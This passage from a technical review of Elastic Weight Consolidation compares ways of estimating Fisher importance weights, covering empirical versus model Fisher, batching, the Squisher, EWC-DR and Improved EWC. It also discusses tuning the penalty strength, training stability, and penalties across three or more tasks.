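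Some objections to the empirical Fisher don't apply to EWC. Martens, who wrote that the empirical and true Fisher differ in "subtle but very important ways", was mainly concerned with optimisers that divide the gradient by the Fisher, as were Kunstner and colleagues. Kunstner and colleagues showed that far from a minimum, using the empirical Fisher can make such an optimiser step in almost the opposite direction to the one the true Fisher would give. EWC avoids that failure because it measures importance at the end of training and multiplies by it instead of dividing. The objections about calibration and overfitting still apply.

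Wiest offers a different justification for the true-label version. Let gₙ be the gradient of the loss on old example n and d the change in the weights. To first order, the loss on that example changes by gₙᵀd. The average of (gₙᵀd)² over the examples is exactly the quadratic form given by the full empirical Fisher. The penalty therefore approximates the average squared change in the old examples' losses, whether or not the matrix estimates the Fisher information well. This aim is coherent and requires labels because the loss does, but it differs from that of the model Fisher, which is to preserve the network's whole prediction. Wiest nonetheless considers the true-label penalty flawed because examples with small loss gradients contribute little to it.

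Some evidence suggests that the two versions can agree on real data. *Affect and Effect* (2026), which classifies emotions from recordings of brain activity, found that the empirical Fisher approached the true one as the sample grew, and that about 500 examples were needed, though that number comes from one dataset. A larger sample removes random error but not the error caused by poor calibration. An overconfident model like the one above would give 0.17 instead of 0.09 no matter how many examples were averaged.

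### Squaring a whole batch

The batched version is probably popular because of PyTorch, the library in which researchers write much of this code. By default, PyTorch returns the combined gradient of a mini-batch and not the gradient of each example, so squaring individual gradients means running the examples one at a time, which is slow. BackPACK, a specialised library, can return individual gradients for a whole batch, but Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) note in *Fishers for Free* that it requires changes to the code and doesn't support some standard layers.

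The shortcut changes the result because adding slopes and then squaring the sum is different from squaring each slope first. If two examples have slopes of +0.1 and −0.1 for the same weight, their squares average 0.01, but the square of their sum is zero. The weight then appears not to matter, although the prediction on each example depends on it. If both slopes are +0.1, the square of their sum is 0.04, four times the average of their squares. If the whole training set is one batch and the weights are at an exact minimum of the loss, the slopes for the true labels sum to zero and every importance is zero.

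The scale changes too, because most code averages the loss over a batch instead of summing it. If the slopes of different examples are unrelated and centred near zero, the square of their average is smaller than the average of their squares by a factor equal to the batch size. With batches of 128, λ would have to be about 128 times larger to give the same penalty.

Most of this trouble disappears if the labels are sampled from the model. Li and colleagues explain that the squared gradient of a batch, suitably rescaled, is then an unbiased estimate of the Fisher. The slope for any input averages to zero under the model's own probabilities, as in the worked example, where 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0. When the sum over a batch is squared, the products of slopes from different examples therefore average to zero, leaving only the individual squares. With true labels the products need not average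 to zero, so the estimate is biased.

Batching still adds noise, because 10,000 inputs in batches of 128 give only about 78 squared batch gradients to average. If all the inputs had p = 0.9, the typical error would be about 16%, compared with less than 3% from squaring each input's gradient separately.

### How much the choice matters

Van de Ven tested all five versions on the split digit and CIFAR-10 tasks described earlier. The digit network had two hidden layers of 400 units, and the CIFAR-10 network was a reduced version of ResNet-18, a standard image network, without pretraining. Each version ran with a wide range of penalty strengths and 30 random seeds. The table gives each version's average accuracy over all five tasks at its best λ, with standard errors, and the time it added to training on CIFAR-10.

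| Estimator | Split MNIST (%) | Split CIFAR-10 (%) | Added time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 ± 0.16 | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 345 s |
| Exact, 500 inputs | 98.93 ± 0.15 | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 41 s |
| Sampled label | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 190 s |
| Empirical Fisher | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 190 s |
| Batched, 128 examples | 99.11 ± 0.16 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 40 s |
| No penalty | 85.41 ± 0.88 | 69.53 ± 1.34 | none |

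All five versions prevent most of the forgetting. They perform almost equally on digits, and on CIFAR-10 each scores about 14 points or more above the unprotected network. Van de Ven considers the exact version substantially better on CIFAR-10. The exact version leads the empirical Fisher there by 1.6 points, which is about 1.6 standard errors if the two sets of runs were independent, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

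The result for 500 inputs is more useful in practice. Using exact values for only those inputs came within 0.4 points of the full exact calculation, added about an eighth as much time, and took no longer than the batched shortcut. However, each task had only two classes, so an exact value required two backward passes per input, whereas 100 classes would require 100 passes.

The best λ varied far more than the best accuracy. On digits, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. Van de Ven's formula sums the gradients within each batch, which would tend to call for a smaller λ, so the code presumably averages them, as most code does. A λ copied from a paper that used the exact version would then make the batched penalty far too weak, and EWC would look much worse than it is. Van de Ven suspects that many published results for EWC could be improved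 by changing how the Fisher is computed. (Van de Ven also writes that EWC sets the diagonal elements of the Fisher to zero, but means the off-diagonal ones.)

Wiest compared sampled labels with true ones in larger pretrained models. Wiest divided each set of importances by its mean to remove differences of scale, then chose λ on separate validation data. In the first test, an image model learned the 200 classes of the ImageNet-R dataset in ten groups of 20, with 128 examples per group for measuring importance. Over ten orderings of the classes, sampled labels gave a final accuracy of 64.8% and true labels 64.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 1.4 points. In the second test, a language model with three billion parameters learned three tasks in sequence. Sampled labels led by 0.55 points on a 100-point scale, and the interval again included zero.

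EWC was slightly more accurate with sampled labels than with true labels in both tests, as it was in van de Ven's CIFAR-10 runs. Neither test shows that sampled labels are better, but there is no sign that doing without true labels makes EWC less accurate.

### Reusing the optimiser's running average

Li and colleagues propose skipping the separate calculation altogether. Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, already keeps a running average of squared gradients for every weight, which it uses to set the size of each step. At training step k it updates this average v by

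vₖ = β vₖ₋₁ + (1 − β) ḡₖ²

where ḡₖ is the average gradient of the current mini-batch and β is usually 0.999. Li and colleagues take the final v as the importance and call it the "Squisher", short for squared gradient accumulator as an approximation of the Fisher.

EWC++, a variant of EWC by Chaudhry and colleagues, is a forerunner of this idea. It keeps a running average of the Fisher during training, which avoids another pass over the data at the end. In their experiments it did at least as well as ordinary EWC. The Squisher goes further by reusing numbers that the optimiser has already computed.

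The accumulator differs from the empirical Fisher in several ways. It squares batch averages instead of individual gradients, which changes both the pattern and the scale of the importances. It also includes gradients from earlier in training, when the weights had different values. With β at 0.999, a squared gradient keeps about 37% of its original influence after 1,000 steps. (Li and colleagues say that the average takes about 10,000 steps to adjust, which would require a β of 0.9999.)

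They tested the method on three sequences of tasks, giving the network the task's identity each time. They split the 100 classes of photographs in CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each. They compared the method with the empirical Fisher, which they call simply "the Fisher". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Sequence | Empirical Fisher | Squisher | Squisher, λ not retuned | No penalty |
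|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 99.59 | 98.59 | 98.85 | 95.93 |
| Permuted MNIST | 94.55 | 94.47 | 92.05 | 78.17 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.53 | 61.82 |

In the results Li and colleagues report, the Squisher did slightly worse than the Fisher in all three, by a point at most, although their text says it did slightly better. Computing the Fisher took about 21 minutes in total for CIFAR-100 and more than four hours for the shuffled digits, while loading and rescaling the accumulator to get the Squisher took less than a second.

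With the λ that suited the Fisher, the Squisher gave no protection against forgetting on CIFAR-100, but it worked once λ was multiplied by N, the number of examples used for the original Fisher. The paper calls this scaling a heuristic without formal justification and recommends searching around the scaled value.

Li and colleagues also separated the effect of squaring whole batches from that of averaging over training, by squaring summed gradients at the end of training without the running average. They got 99.46%, 95.59% and 75.38% on the three sequences. These scores are close to the empirical Fisher's, as van de Ven's batched results were.

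The Squisher did much worse in one harder test, where the network had to identify both the digit in an image and the shuffled-digit task the image came from. Accuracy was 48.3% with the Fisher, 29.6% with the Squisher and 46.7% with no penalty. EWC helps little in that setting even with the Fisher, but using the Squisher was worse than using no penalty at all.

The Squisher averages gradients that were computed during training with the true labels. It needs no inputs or labels after training, so it is useful when the old data are gone. However, it requires the optimiser's saved state, which developers rarely publish with a model.

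### Choosing an estimator

For a classifier with few classes, the best choice is to compute the exact Fisher on a random subset of inputs. This needs no labels, and a few hundred inputs were enough in van de Ven's tests. When time is short, van de Ven advises using fewer inputs before switching to a cruder formula. Repeating the calculation on a second random subset is a quick way to check whether the importances are stable.

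The exact sum takes too much compute when there are hundreds of classes, or when a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. The natural choice is then to sample one label per input and use as many inputs as compute allows. With 100 classes, 50,000 backward passes can give exact values for 500 inputs or cover one sampled label for each of 50,000 inputs.

If the software returns only batch gradients, sampling the labels from the model removes the bias that true labels would cause. When the loss is an average over the batch, the squared gradients must be multiplied by the batch size. Smaller batches reduce the noise because they give more squared gradients to average.

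If the old inputs are no longer available but the optimiser's state is, the accumulator is a reasonable substitute, though the search for λ then starts at about N times the usual value. The empirical Fisher makes sense for reproducing a published baseline or for keeping the loss on each labelled example steady. It takes no less computation than using sampled labels.

Researchers should report whichever version they use in enough detail for others to repeat the calculation, including the number of inputs, the source of the labels, the batch size, and whether the loss was summed or averaged. If any of these change, they should search for λ again.

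## When confident predictions make weights look unimportant

The gradients in the empirical Fisher shrink as the network fits its training labels. EWC measures importance at the end of task A, when the examples that the network fits best have the smallest gradients and so add the least to the importance weights. The model Fisher has the same weakness in a milder form. Two methods published in 2026, EWC-DR and Improved EWC, are meant to correct this. In the papers' own tests, EWC-DR beat plain EWC by tens of percentage points and Improved EWC beat it by two, but much of the difference between these gains seems to come from how well plain EWC was tuned in each paper.

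### How fast the contributions shrink

For a softmax classifier with the usual loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the score of class k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 1 − ε. The slope for that class's score is then −ε, and the slopes for the other classes add up to ε. The slope for weight i combines them:

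∂loss/∂θᵢ = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) J_k

where J_k is again the slope of class k's score with respect to the weight. The whole sum is of order ε, so its square, which is what the example adds to the empirical Fisher, is of order ε².

The model Fisher draws labels from the network's own probabilities. The draw is the favoured class with probability 1 − ε, and the squared slope is then of order ε², as before. With probability ε it is some other class, and the squared slope is of order 1 because the network assigned that label almost no probability. The average is therefore of order ε.

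The contributions shrink unevenly, so a larger λ can't compensate. In the one-weight, two-class model from earlier, an example fitted with 90% confidence counts 10,000 times as much in the empirical Fisher as one fitted with 99.9% confidence, and 90 times as much in the model Fisher. Weights that matter only for the well-learned examples therefore get little protection.

The model Fisher's decline of order ε reflects a real flattening of the loss around a confident prediction. Kunstner and colleagues show that the model Fisher equals the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, a standard approximation to the Hessian whose error vanishes when the network fits the data perfectly. The empirical Fisher falls faster than the curvature does.

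High confidence also makes estimates of the model Fisher from sampled labels less reliable, because nearly all of the total comes from labels that are rarely drawn. If the model were 99.9% confident on every input, an estimate from 500 inputs with one sampled label each would typically be off by about 140% of the true value.

### Reversing the logits

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, call the effect gradient vanishing. They attribute it to the Fisher information in general, but the formula they analyse uses true labels, so the ε² decline belongs to the empirical Fisher. Their remedy, EWC-DR (the letters stand for "done right"), appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR. While measuring importance, and at no other time, it reverses the sign of every class score, or logit, before applying the softmax:

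p̃_k = exp(−f_k) / Σⱼ exp(−fⱼ)

The slope for class k's score now has size |y_k − p̃_k|, where p̃_k is the reversed probability. If the network is confident and correct, the true class has a reversed probability near 0, so its slope has size near 1. With two classes, the reversal swaps the probabilities. In the one-weight model, an example fitted at 99% then adds 0.98, compared with 0.0001 under the empirical Fisher. An example the network gets badly wrong adds very little. The method still requires the true labels, and the rest of EWC stays the same.

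Liu and Chang argue that the wrong classes contribute almost nothing because their reversed probabilities stay small. This is true only if there are many wrong classes with similar scores. The reversed probabilities add up to one, so the wrong classes share nearly all of the total, and the class with the lowest score gets the most. With scores of 6, 1 and 0, the ordinary probabilities are 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%, and the reversed ones are 0.2%, 26.8% and 73.0%. The final-layer weights for the third class get about seven times the importance of those for the second, even though the second is the more likely mistake.

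The EWC-DR paper reports a similar result. It uses images of one CIFAR-100 class to measure the importance of the final-layer weights belonging to five classes. Plain EWC scores the true class's weights at 0.219, with one of the wrong classes a fairly close second at 0.136. EWC-DR ranks that wrong class last, at 2.51, compared with 41.38 for the true class.

### A large gain over a weak baseline

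The main tests were class-incremental. The network learns the classes one group at a time, keeps no old images, and at the end must choose among all the classes without being told which group an image came from. In the "big start" version, the network learns 40 or 50 of the 100 classes first and the rest in equal groups. In the "equal split" version, all the groups are the same size. Liu and Chang trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and averaged three runs. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100 in per cent and the share of all classes in the last group.

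| Setting | Classes in last group | EWC | EWC-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big start, 5 added tasks | 10 | 14.6 | 50.2 |
| Big start, 10 added tasks | 5 | 11.5 | 44.9 |
| Big start, 20 added tasks | 3 | 6.2 | 35.9 |
| Equal split, 5 tasks | 20 | 17.8 | 46.9 |
| Equal split, 10 tasks | 10 | 10.6 | 29.4 |
| Equal split, 20 tasks | 5 | 5.5 | 18.0 |

The gap was even wider on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at 11.4% against 66.2%, when a large first task was followed by five more. In the corresponding CIFAR-100 test, the best of the other methods, Memory Aware Synapses, reached 35.4%.

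The scores in the EWC column are suspicious. A network that remembered only the last group of classes could score at most that group's share of the total, and EWC scored almost exactly that in the equal-split tests on all three of the paper's datasets. We would expect this result if the penalty were too weak to have any effect.

Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, whose batched shortcut, van de Ven found, works well only with a much larger λ. In one setting, they varied λ from 1,000 to 50,000 for EWC-DR and got the best results between 10,000 and 20,000. They don't give a λ for the EWC baseline or report searching for one. They measured the importance of the true class's final-layer weights as 189 times as high under EWC-DR as under EWC. For those weights, EWC would need a λ of roughly two to four million to match the best EWC-DR penalty.

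The batching probably also hurts EWC more than EWC-DR, though the published pseudocode for EWC-DR squares mini-batch gradients too. Near a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of different examples largely cancel when summed. The reversed loss is far from a minimum, so the gradients for images of the same class tend to point in similar directions and cancel less.

The vision-language test has a similar problem. A pretrained model learned four tasks in sequence, starting with questions about images and ending with multiple-choice questions that require common sense. Average final accuracy was 43.0% with EWC and 52.6% with EWC-DR. On the second task, which asks whether a statement fits a pair of photographs, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 52.1% with EWC and from 72.8% to 66.5% with EWC-DR, where guessing gives 50%. The model lost 91% of what it had gained by learning that task with EWC,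 and 27% with EWC-DR. The more protective penalty did not reduce accuracy on the last task, which was 59.3% and 59.4% for the two methods, so EWC's penalty could probably have been strengthened as well. Liu and Chang took their hyperparameters from an existing benchmark and report no separate search for either method.

Wiest compared the two methods after searching for a λ for each. On ImageNet-R, with a pretrained image model, EWC reached 59.8% and EWC-DR 56.9%. The chosen λ was 333 for EWC and 3 for EWC-DR, a ratio of about 110, which suggests that the methods differ greatly in scale here too. On a three-task language sequence, they tied at 59.7%. On VOC, a dataset where the model labels every pixel, EWC-DR scored 0.31 and EWC 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

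The segmentation result may also reflect poor tuning. The unprotected network also scored 0.09, and the search selected a λ of 0.11 for EWC and 243 for EWC-DR, so it may never have found a strength at which EWC had any effect. Wiest's tests used pretrained models and different tasks, so they don't show what a well-tuned EWC would have scored in Liu and Chang's experiments, but they make it unlikely that reversing the logits generally adds close to 35 points.

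### Dividing out the size of the gradient

Improved EWC starts from what the penalty should preserve. If the aim is to keep each old example's loss unchanged, a first-order approximation leads to the empirical Fisher, as the previous section explained. Wiest objects that this aim gives a well-fitted example almost no protection, even though later training can still make the network forget it.

Wiest therefore changes the aim. For each old example, consider every set of class scores that would give the same loss as the current scores. These form a surface, called a level set, like a contour line on a map. The loss changes by roughly the slope times the distance that the scores move off this surface. Plain EWC penalises the square of the change in loss. Improved EWC penalises the square of the distance, so it divides by the squared slope. The importance of weight i becomes

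Fᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ gₙᵢ² / (sₙ + τ), where sₙ = Σ_k (p_k − y_k)²

gₙᵢ is the slope of the loss on example n with respect to weight i, sₙ is the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the scores, and the damping τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For an example fitted with probability 1 − ε, sₙ lies between ε² and 2ε², so dividing by it cancels the ε² in the numerator. The computation still needs only one gradient per example.

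Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) had already devised this normalisation for natural gradient optimisers in *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. These optimisers divide by the Fisher, so small gradients cause the opposite problem by giving well-trained examples too much influence over each step.

The table gives one example's contribution in the one-weight model under all four rules, leaving out the damping.

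| Probability of true class | Empirical Fisher | Model Fisher | EWC-DR | Improved EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.998 | 0.5 |

The last column is constant because with two classes the gradient with respect to the scores always points along the same line. The label affects only its length and sign, and the formula removes both. Without damping, importance therefore doesn't depend on the true labels when there are two classes. With three or more classes, the direction depends on the label, so in general Improved EWC needs labelled data.

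### Two points on ImageNet-R

Wiest tested Improved EWC most carefully in the same evaluation that compared sampled labels with true ones. Wiest rescaled every set of importances to the same average, so the comparison measures only the effect of uneven weighting, not overall size. On ImageNet-R, Improved EWC reached 66.2% and EWC with the empirical Fisher reached 64.2%, a gain of 2.00 points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07).

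Sampled labels gave 64.8%, between the other two, as the table above would suggest. Computing the model Fisher exactly might have done better, because sampling adds noise. All three methods did best in validation with the largest of the five available values of λ, and Wiest did not try larger ones, so any of them might have done better with a wider range. Training on all the classes together gave 82.0%, a gap much too large for the choice of estimator to close.

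On TRACE, a benchmark of language tasks, EWC and Improved EWC tied. Improved EWC was behind by 0.11 points, with an interval for the difference from −1.48 to 1.27. This is little evidence about which method is better, because the penalty had little effect on TRACE. EWC scored 57.0%, the same as training with no protection against forgetting.

In the broader and less strictly controlled study that included EWC-DR, Improved EWC scored highest of the three on ImageNet-R, at 63.3%, and on VOC, at 0.47. It was slightly behind plain EWC in forecasting and image generation. The weak λ chosen for EWC is a likelier explanation for the size of the VOC gain than uneven weighting. Wiest measured how widely the examples' contributions to the empirical Fisher varied in four other settings. In classification, the middle 90% of contributions spanned more than three orders of magnitude, and Improved EWC narrowed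 that range at least tenfold. In a simple segmentation task, the spread was about the same under both methods.

### Flipped labels

Improved EWC also removes most of the extra weight that the empirical Fisher gives to wrong labels. In the two-class test mentioned earlier, Wiest trained a small network on 512 points with 5% of the labels flipped, then split each importance matrix into the parts from correct and flipped examples. The flipped examples supplied 78% of the empirical Fisher's trace (the sum of its diagonal entries), but only 5% of the trace of the corrected matrix. The squared gradient at the scores averaged 81 times as large for flipped examples as for correct ones.

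The direction of greatest importance also changed. Wiest compared it with the direction obtained from the correct examples alone, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The direction from the empirical Fisher scored 0.43, and the one from the corrected matrix scored 1.00.

A two-class test favours Improved EWC because its importances barely depend on the labels when there are only two classes. Each flipped example then counts about as much as any other, so the algebra predicts a 5% share. When Wiest flipped 10% and 20% of the labels, the shares were 10% and 20%.

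CIFAR-100 is a fairer test because it has 100 classes. With clean labels, and with the network told which task each image came from, final accuracy was 56.2% for EWC, 59.3% for EWC-DR and 59.8% for Improved EWC. With a quarter of the training labels flipped, accuracy was 27.7%, 46.0% and 53.2%. The flipped labels also damaged the original training under all three methods, so the differences in how much accuracy fell come from the penalties. Neither test included the model Fisher.

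### The case for plain EWC

When the gradient is small, a small change in the weights barely changes the loss. Wiest grants that plain EWC's neglect of confident examples is "coherent with its derivation". A penalty has to leave some weights free to change for task B, and it seems sensible to choose those whose changes harm task A least.

This defence is weak because weights move more than a little. In the one-weight model, a probability of 99% corresponds to θ = 4.6. If training on task B pulls θ down to 0, the probability falls to 50% and the loss rises by 0.68. Using only the gradient at the starting point gives an estimated rise of 0.046, about a fifteenth of the true figure. Adding the curvature term increases the estimate to 0.15, which is still far too low.

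Even so, confident examples need less protection than uncertain ones. A prediction of 90% corresponds to θ = 2.2, so θ can move about twice as far from the 99% prediction before the predicted class changes. For the penalty at that point to be the same in both cases, the importance of the 99% example should be about 4 times lower. The model Fisher makes it 9 times lower and the empirical Fisher 100 times lower, while undamped Improved EWC gives both examples the same importance. The model Fisher comes closest on this measure, and it needs no labels. An example with one weight and two classes can't show which method is best for deep networks, but it suggests that removing the effect of confidence entirely goes too far.

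The damping brings some of that effect back. It multiplies each example's undamped contribution by s/(s + τ), and Wiest sets τ to 1% of the median s. This barely changes the contributions of examples with typical gradients. Because s grows with ε², an example whose ε is a tenth of the median example's keeps about half of its contribution, and one whose ε is a hundredth keeps about 1%. When the network fits an example perfectly, the undamped formula gives 0/0, and Wiest's code sets that example's contribution to zero. If it fits every example perfectly, all the importances are zero and the penalty disappears, as it does with the empirical Fisher.

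Stronger damping may be better. Raising τ to the full median, which halves the median example's contribution, improved accuracy by 2.6 points in a single validation run on ImageNet-R. One run is weak evidence, but that gain is larger than the average gain of Improved EWC over EWC.

### How the fault shows up in practice

Lim and See (2026) encountered this fault in *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*, where they trained a network to forecast how batteries wear out. They measured the importance of the weights after training converged, and nearly every value was close to zero. During later training, the penalty was about a ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss, and they called it "functionally inactive".

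Their solution was to measure importance at the tenth pass through the data, before the gradients had become very small. This makes the penalty larger, but the importances then describe a network that is still learning rather than the one whose weights serve as the anchor. Training in stages with this version of EWC gave 3.3 times the error of training on all the data at once. That result is weak evidence about whether the fix works, because the batches of batteries were so similar that EWC had little forgetting to prevent.

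Using the model Fisher would have been a better remedy. With squared error, the slope of the loss is the prediction error times the slope of the output, so the empirical Fisher approaches zero as the errors do. The model Fisher is, up to a constant, the average squared slope of the output, so it doesn't shrink as the fit improves.

The ratio that Lim and See examined is the easiest warning sign to check. It is useful only some way into training on task B, because the penalty is always zero at the start, when the weights are still at their anchor. If the ratio stays tiny and the network forgets task A as quickly as it does with λ = 0, the penalty is having no effect. A much larger λ may fix this.

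Uneven weighting is harder to detect, since the penalty can be strong overall and still protect the wrong weights. One test is to measure how much each old example contributes to the total importance and see whether a few examples supply most of it. Reading those examples will often show whether they are hard cases or labelling mistakes. Another test is to compute the exact model Fisher on a few hundred of the same inputs, rescale both sets of importances to an average of one, and compare them weight by weight. If they still differ widely, changing λ alone won't correct the difference.

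## Setting the strength and adding further tasks

In principle, λ needs no tuning. Bayes' rule counts every example once, whichever task it comes from, so the old task should weigh in proportion to its size. Let N_A and N_B be the numbers of examples in tasks A and B. If both the loss on B and the Fisher are averages over examples, the derivation gives the objective

N_B L_B(θ) + (N_A/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ∗ᵢ)²

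Dividing by N_B turns this into the usual EWC objective with λ = N_A/N_B. For 60,000 old examples and 6,000 new ones, λ should be 10. If the code sums the new loss instead of averaging it, λ should be N_A.

### Why people tune it anyway

The best λ in an experiment can be very far from this value. In *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image model on ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes in turn. The groups are the same size, so λ should be 1, but the best value was 100,000 with the exact Fisher computed on 500 random images, and 10 million with the empirical Fisher.

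The one-weight model roughly predicts the factor of 100 between the two estimators. When that model is right and 99% confident, the exact importance is 99 times the empirical one. The diagonal approximation may help explain the remaining factor of 100,000. It ignores interactions between weights, so if n weights move together in a direction that matters to the old task, it can underestimate the damage by a factor of up to n. The two-weight example showed a factor of two, and this image model has tens of millions of weights. Differences in how the code scales the loss or the Fisher may also contribute.

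The Laplace approximation tends to make the posterior too narrow, which calls for a smaller λ. Huszár presents the adjustable strength as a way to control this error. Bayes' rule also weighs all examples equally, but a developer may care much more about the old skill than the new one and would then want a larger λ.

EWC's results can stay flat as λ changes because the penalty is too weak to matter at any of the values tested. This may have happened in *Evaluating the Impact of Task Granularity on Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), where Alyamac, Janmeda and colleagues taught a ResNet-18 to tell vehicles from reptiles and then to name ten specific classes of them. EWC's results barely changed as λ rose from 0.01 to 10, while a uniform penalty did worse as its strength approached 1. They conclude that EWC is more robust to the choice of λ, but I hesitate to credit the Fisher.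 They computed the empirical Fisher after 50 passes through 2,500 images, by which time most of the gradients, and therefore the Fisher values, were probably tiny, whereas the uniform penalty gives every weight an importance of 1. The results also come from a single random seed.

### A limit set by the learning rate

A large λ can also make training unstable. Consider gradient descent on the penalty alone, with learning rate η. Each step multiplies a weight's distance from its anchor by

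1 − ηλFᵢ

The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so ηλFᵢ must stay below 2.

With η = 0.01 and λ = 1,000, the limit is an importance of 0.2. A weight with importance 0.1 returns to its anchor in one step. At 0.19, each step multiplies the weight's deviation from its anchor by −0.9, so the weight overshoots each time but still settles. At 0.25, the factor is −1.5, and a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 0.058 in ten steps.

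The largest importance sets the limit on λ for the whole network, even if nearly all the others are thousands of times smaller. The curvature of task B's loss lowers that limit further. Adam rescales its steps, so an excessive λ is more likely to make the weight with that importance jitter around its anchor than diverge.

Lowering the learning rate or capping the largest importances restores stability. A third option is to take the step on B's loss first and then divide each weight's distance from its anchor by 1 + ηλFᵢ. This divisor is never below 1, so the penalty can't make the weight diverge at any λ. Without one of these fixes, a researcher searching over λ may reject every strong penalty because those runs diverge, and then conclude that EWC gives little protection.

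### Choosing λ after the old data are gone

The best time to choose λ is before deleting the old data. A developer can hold back part of task A as a stand-in for the new task, try several values of λ on it, and use the best one for the new task, adjusted for the change in N_A/N_B. Some evidence suggests that λ carries over when the model and the code stay the same. Zheng and colleagues set λ to 10 million for four image datasets and got good results on all four without tuning it for each.

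Even if the old data are gone, the developer still has the old network, because the anchor is a complete copy of its weights. The developer can run the old and new networks on similar inputs from elsewhere, such as public images of the same kind, and measure how often they agree, which requires no labels. The smallest λ that keeps agreement above a chosen level leaves the most room for learning B. The check is less reliable when the substitute inputs differ more from the old data.

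When no such inputs exist, the stored importances still give a rough estimate of the damage, since the penalty divided by λ approximates the average shift in the old predictions. Huszár suggests using each task's penalty in a similar way, to track how performance on that task changes as new tasks arrive. A high value is a useful warning, but the diagonal approximation can make the estimate far too low, so a low value is only weak evidence that the old predictions have been preserved.

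### The third task

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed adding a penalty for each finished task, anchored at the weights the network had when that task ended. With two tasks there is only one penalty, but Huszár showed that from the third task onwards this scheme no longer follows from Bayes' rule.

The problem appears even in a network with one weight. Let task A's loss be ½θ² and task B's be ½(θ − 2)². Both have precision (curvature) 1, and their optima are 0 and 2. Training on A ends at 0. Training on B with λ = 1 then minimises ½(θ − 2)² + ½θ² and ends at 1, which is the best weight for both tasks together.

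When task C arrives, the separate penalties add up to

½θ² + ½(θ − 1)²

which is lowest at 0.5. If C's loss doesn't depend on this weight, training moves it from 1 to 0.5, and the combined loss on A and B rises from 1 to 1.25. Task A has counted twice. It has its own penalty, and it also affects B's anchor, which is at 1 instead of 2 only because A's penalty held it back.

Huszár corrects this by keeping a single penalty, anchored at the latest weights, and summing the precisions. Here that penalty is ½ × 2 × (θ − 1)², which differs from the true combined loss only by a constant. If task C has precision 1 and its optimum at 4, the single penalty leads to a weight of 2, which minimizes the combined loss on all three tasks, while the separate penalties lead to 1.67.

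Tuning the penalty strengths can hide the bias towards early tasks. Suppose B's penalty has strength 9 and A's has strength 1. Their joint centre moves to 0.9, close to the right answer. But the total precision is 10 when it should be 2, so the parameters can move much less when learning task C. Huszár warns that if software sets the strengths automatically, experiments may never reveal the bias.

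There is still a reason to keep separate penalties, which is to be able to revisit a dataset. Huszár derives corrected anchors for that purpose. For task B the corrected anchor is

[(λ_A F_A + λ_B F_B) θ∗_B − λ_A F_A θ∗_A] / (λ_B F_B)

In the example this is (2 × 1 − 1 × 0)/1 = 2, B's own optimum. To revisit B, training drops B's penalty and treats the data as new. (Huszár's printed general formula leaves out the λ in the denominator.)

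### The reply, and a practical objection

Huszár's note appeared in 2018 as a letter in *PNAS*, which had published EWC, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied there. They agreed that the two forms of the penalty differ when there are more than two tasks, but defended their own by pointing to its results. In the title of their reply, they called the penalty "empirically valid".

Huszár reported no experiments, and it is unclear what moving the anchor does in a nonlinear network. *Progress & Compress*, which shares three authors with the EWC paper, objects that once the penalty is centred on the latest weights, nothing pulls the network back towards the weights it had after the older tasks, so it remembers those tasks less well. The paper demonstrates this in its appendix. Moving the anchor also relies on importances measured at the old weights, and measuring them again at the new ones would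 require the old data and too much computation.

I think both sides are right about different cases. In the one-weight example, task A's loss is exactly quadratic and training on B ends at the joint optimum. In a real network, training on B may already have made the network worse at A. A penalty centred on the resulting weights then keeps it worse, while an extra penalty centred on the weights learned from A pulls the network part of the way back. Counting A twice is a mistake in the Bayesian derivation, but it can help when the approximation is poor.

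### Online EWC

*Progress & Compress* (2018) uses EWC inside a larger system. One network learns each new task freely, and a second network, which holds all earlier skills, then learns to imitate it under an EWC penalty. For that penalty the paper introduces online EWC, which keeps the single moving anchor and adds a decay factor γ, usually a little below 1. After task k, the stored importance becomes

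F∗ₖ = γF∗ₖ₋₁ + Fₖ

and the next penalty uses γF∗ₖ with the latest weights as the anchor. Some code leaves out the extra γ in the penalty, which changes only the overall scale, so λ can absorb it.

With γ = 0.9, a task's contribution falls to 35% of its original size after ten more tasks. If every task adds the same importance, the total levels off at ten times that amount. The network therefore forgets old tasks gradually and keeps some capacity free, unlike in plain EWC, where importances keep accumulating. Setting γ to 1 gives Huszár's version, which van de Ven used for the estimator comparison described earlier.

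The decay also handles repeated tasks. When a task comes back, Huszár's method has to find and remove that task's old penalty. Online EWC weakens all the old penalties a little whenever the task changes, so only the change has to be detected. A shift in simple statistics, such as the rewards an agent receives, is often enough for this.

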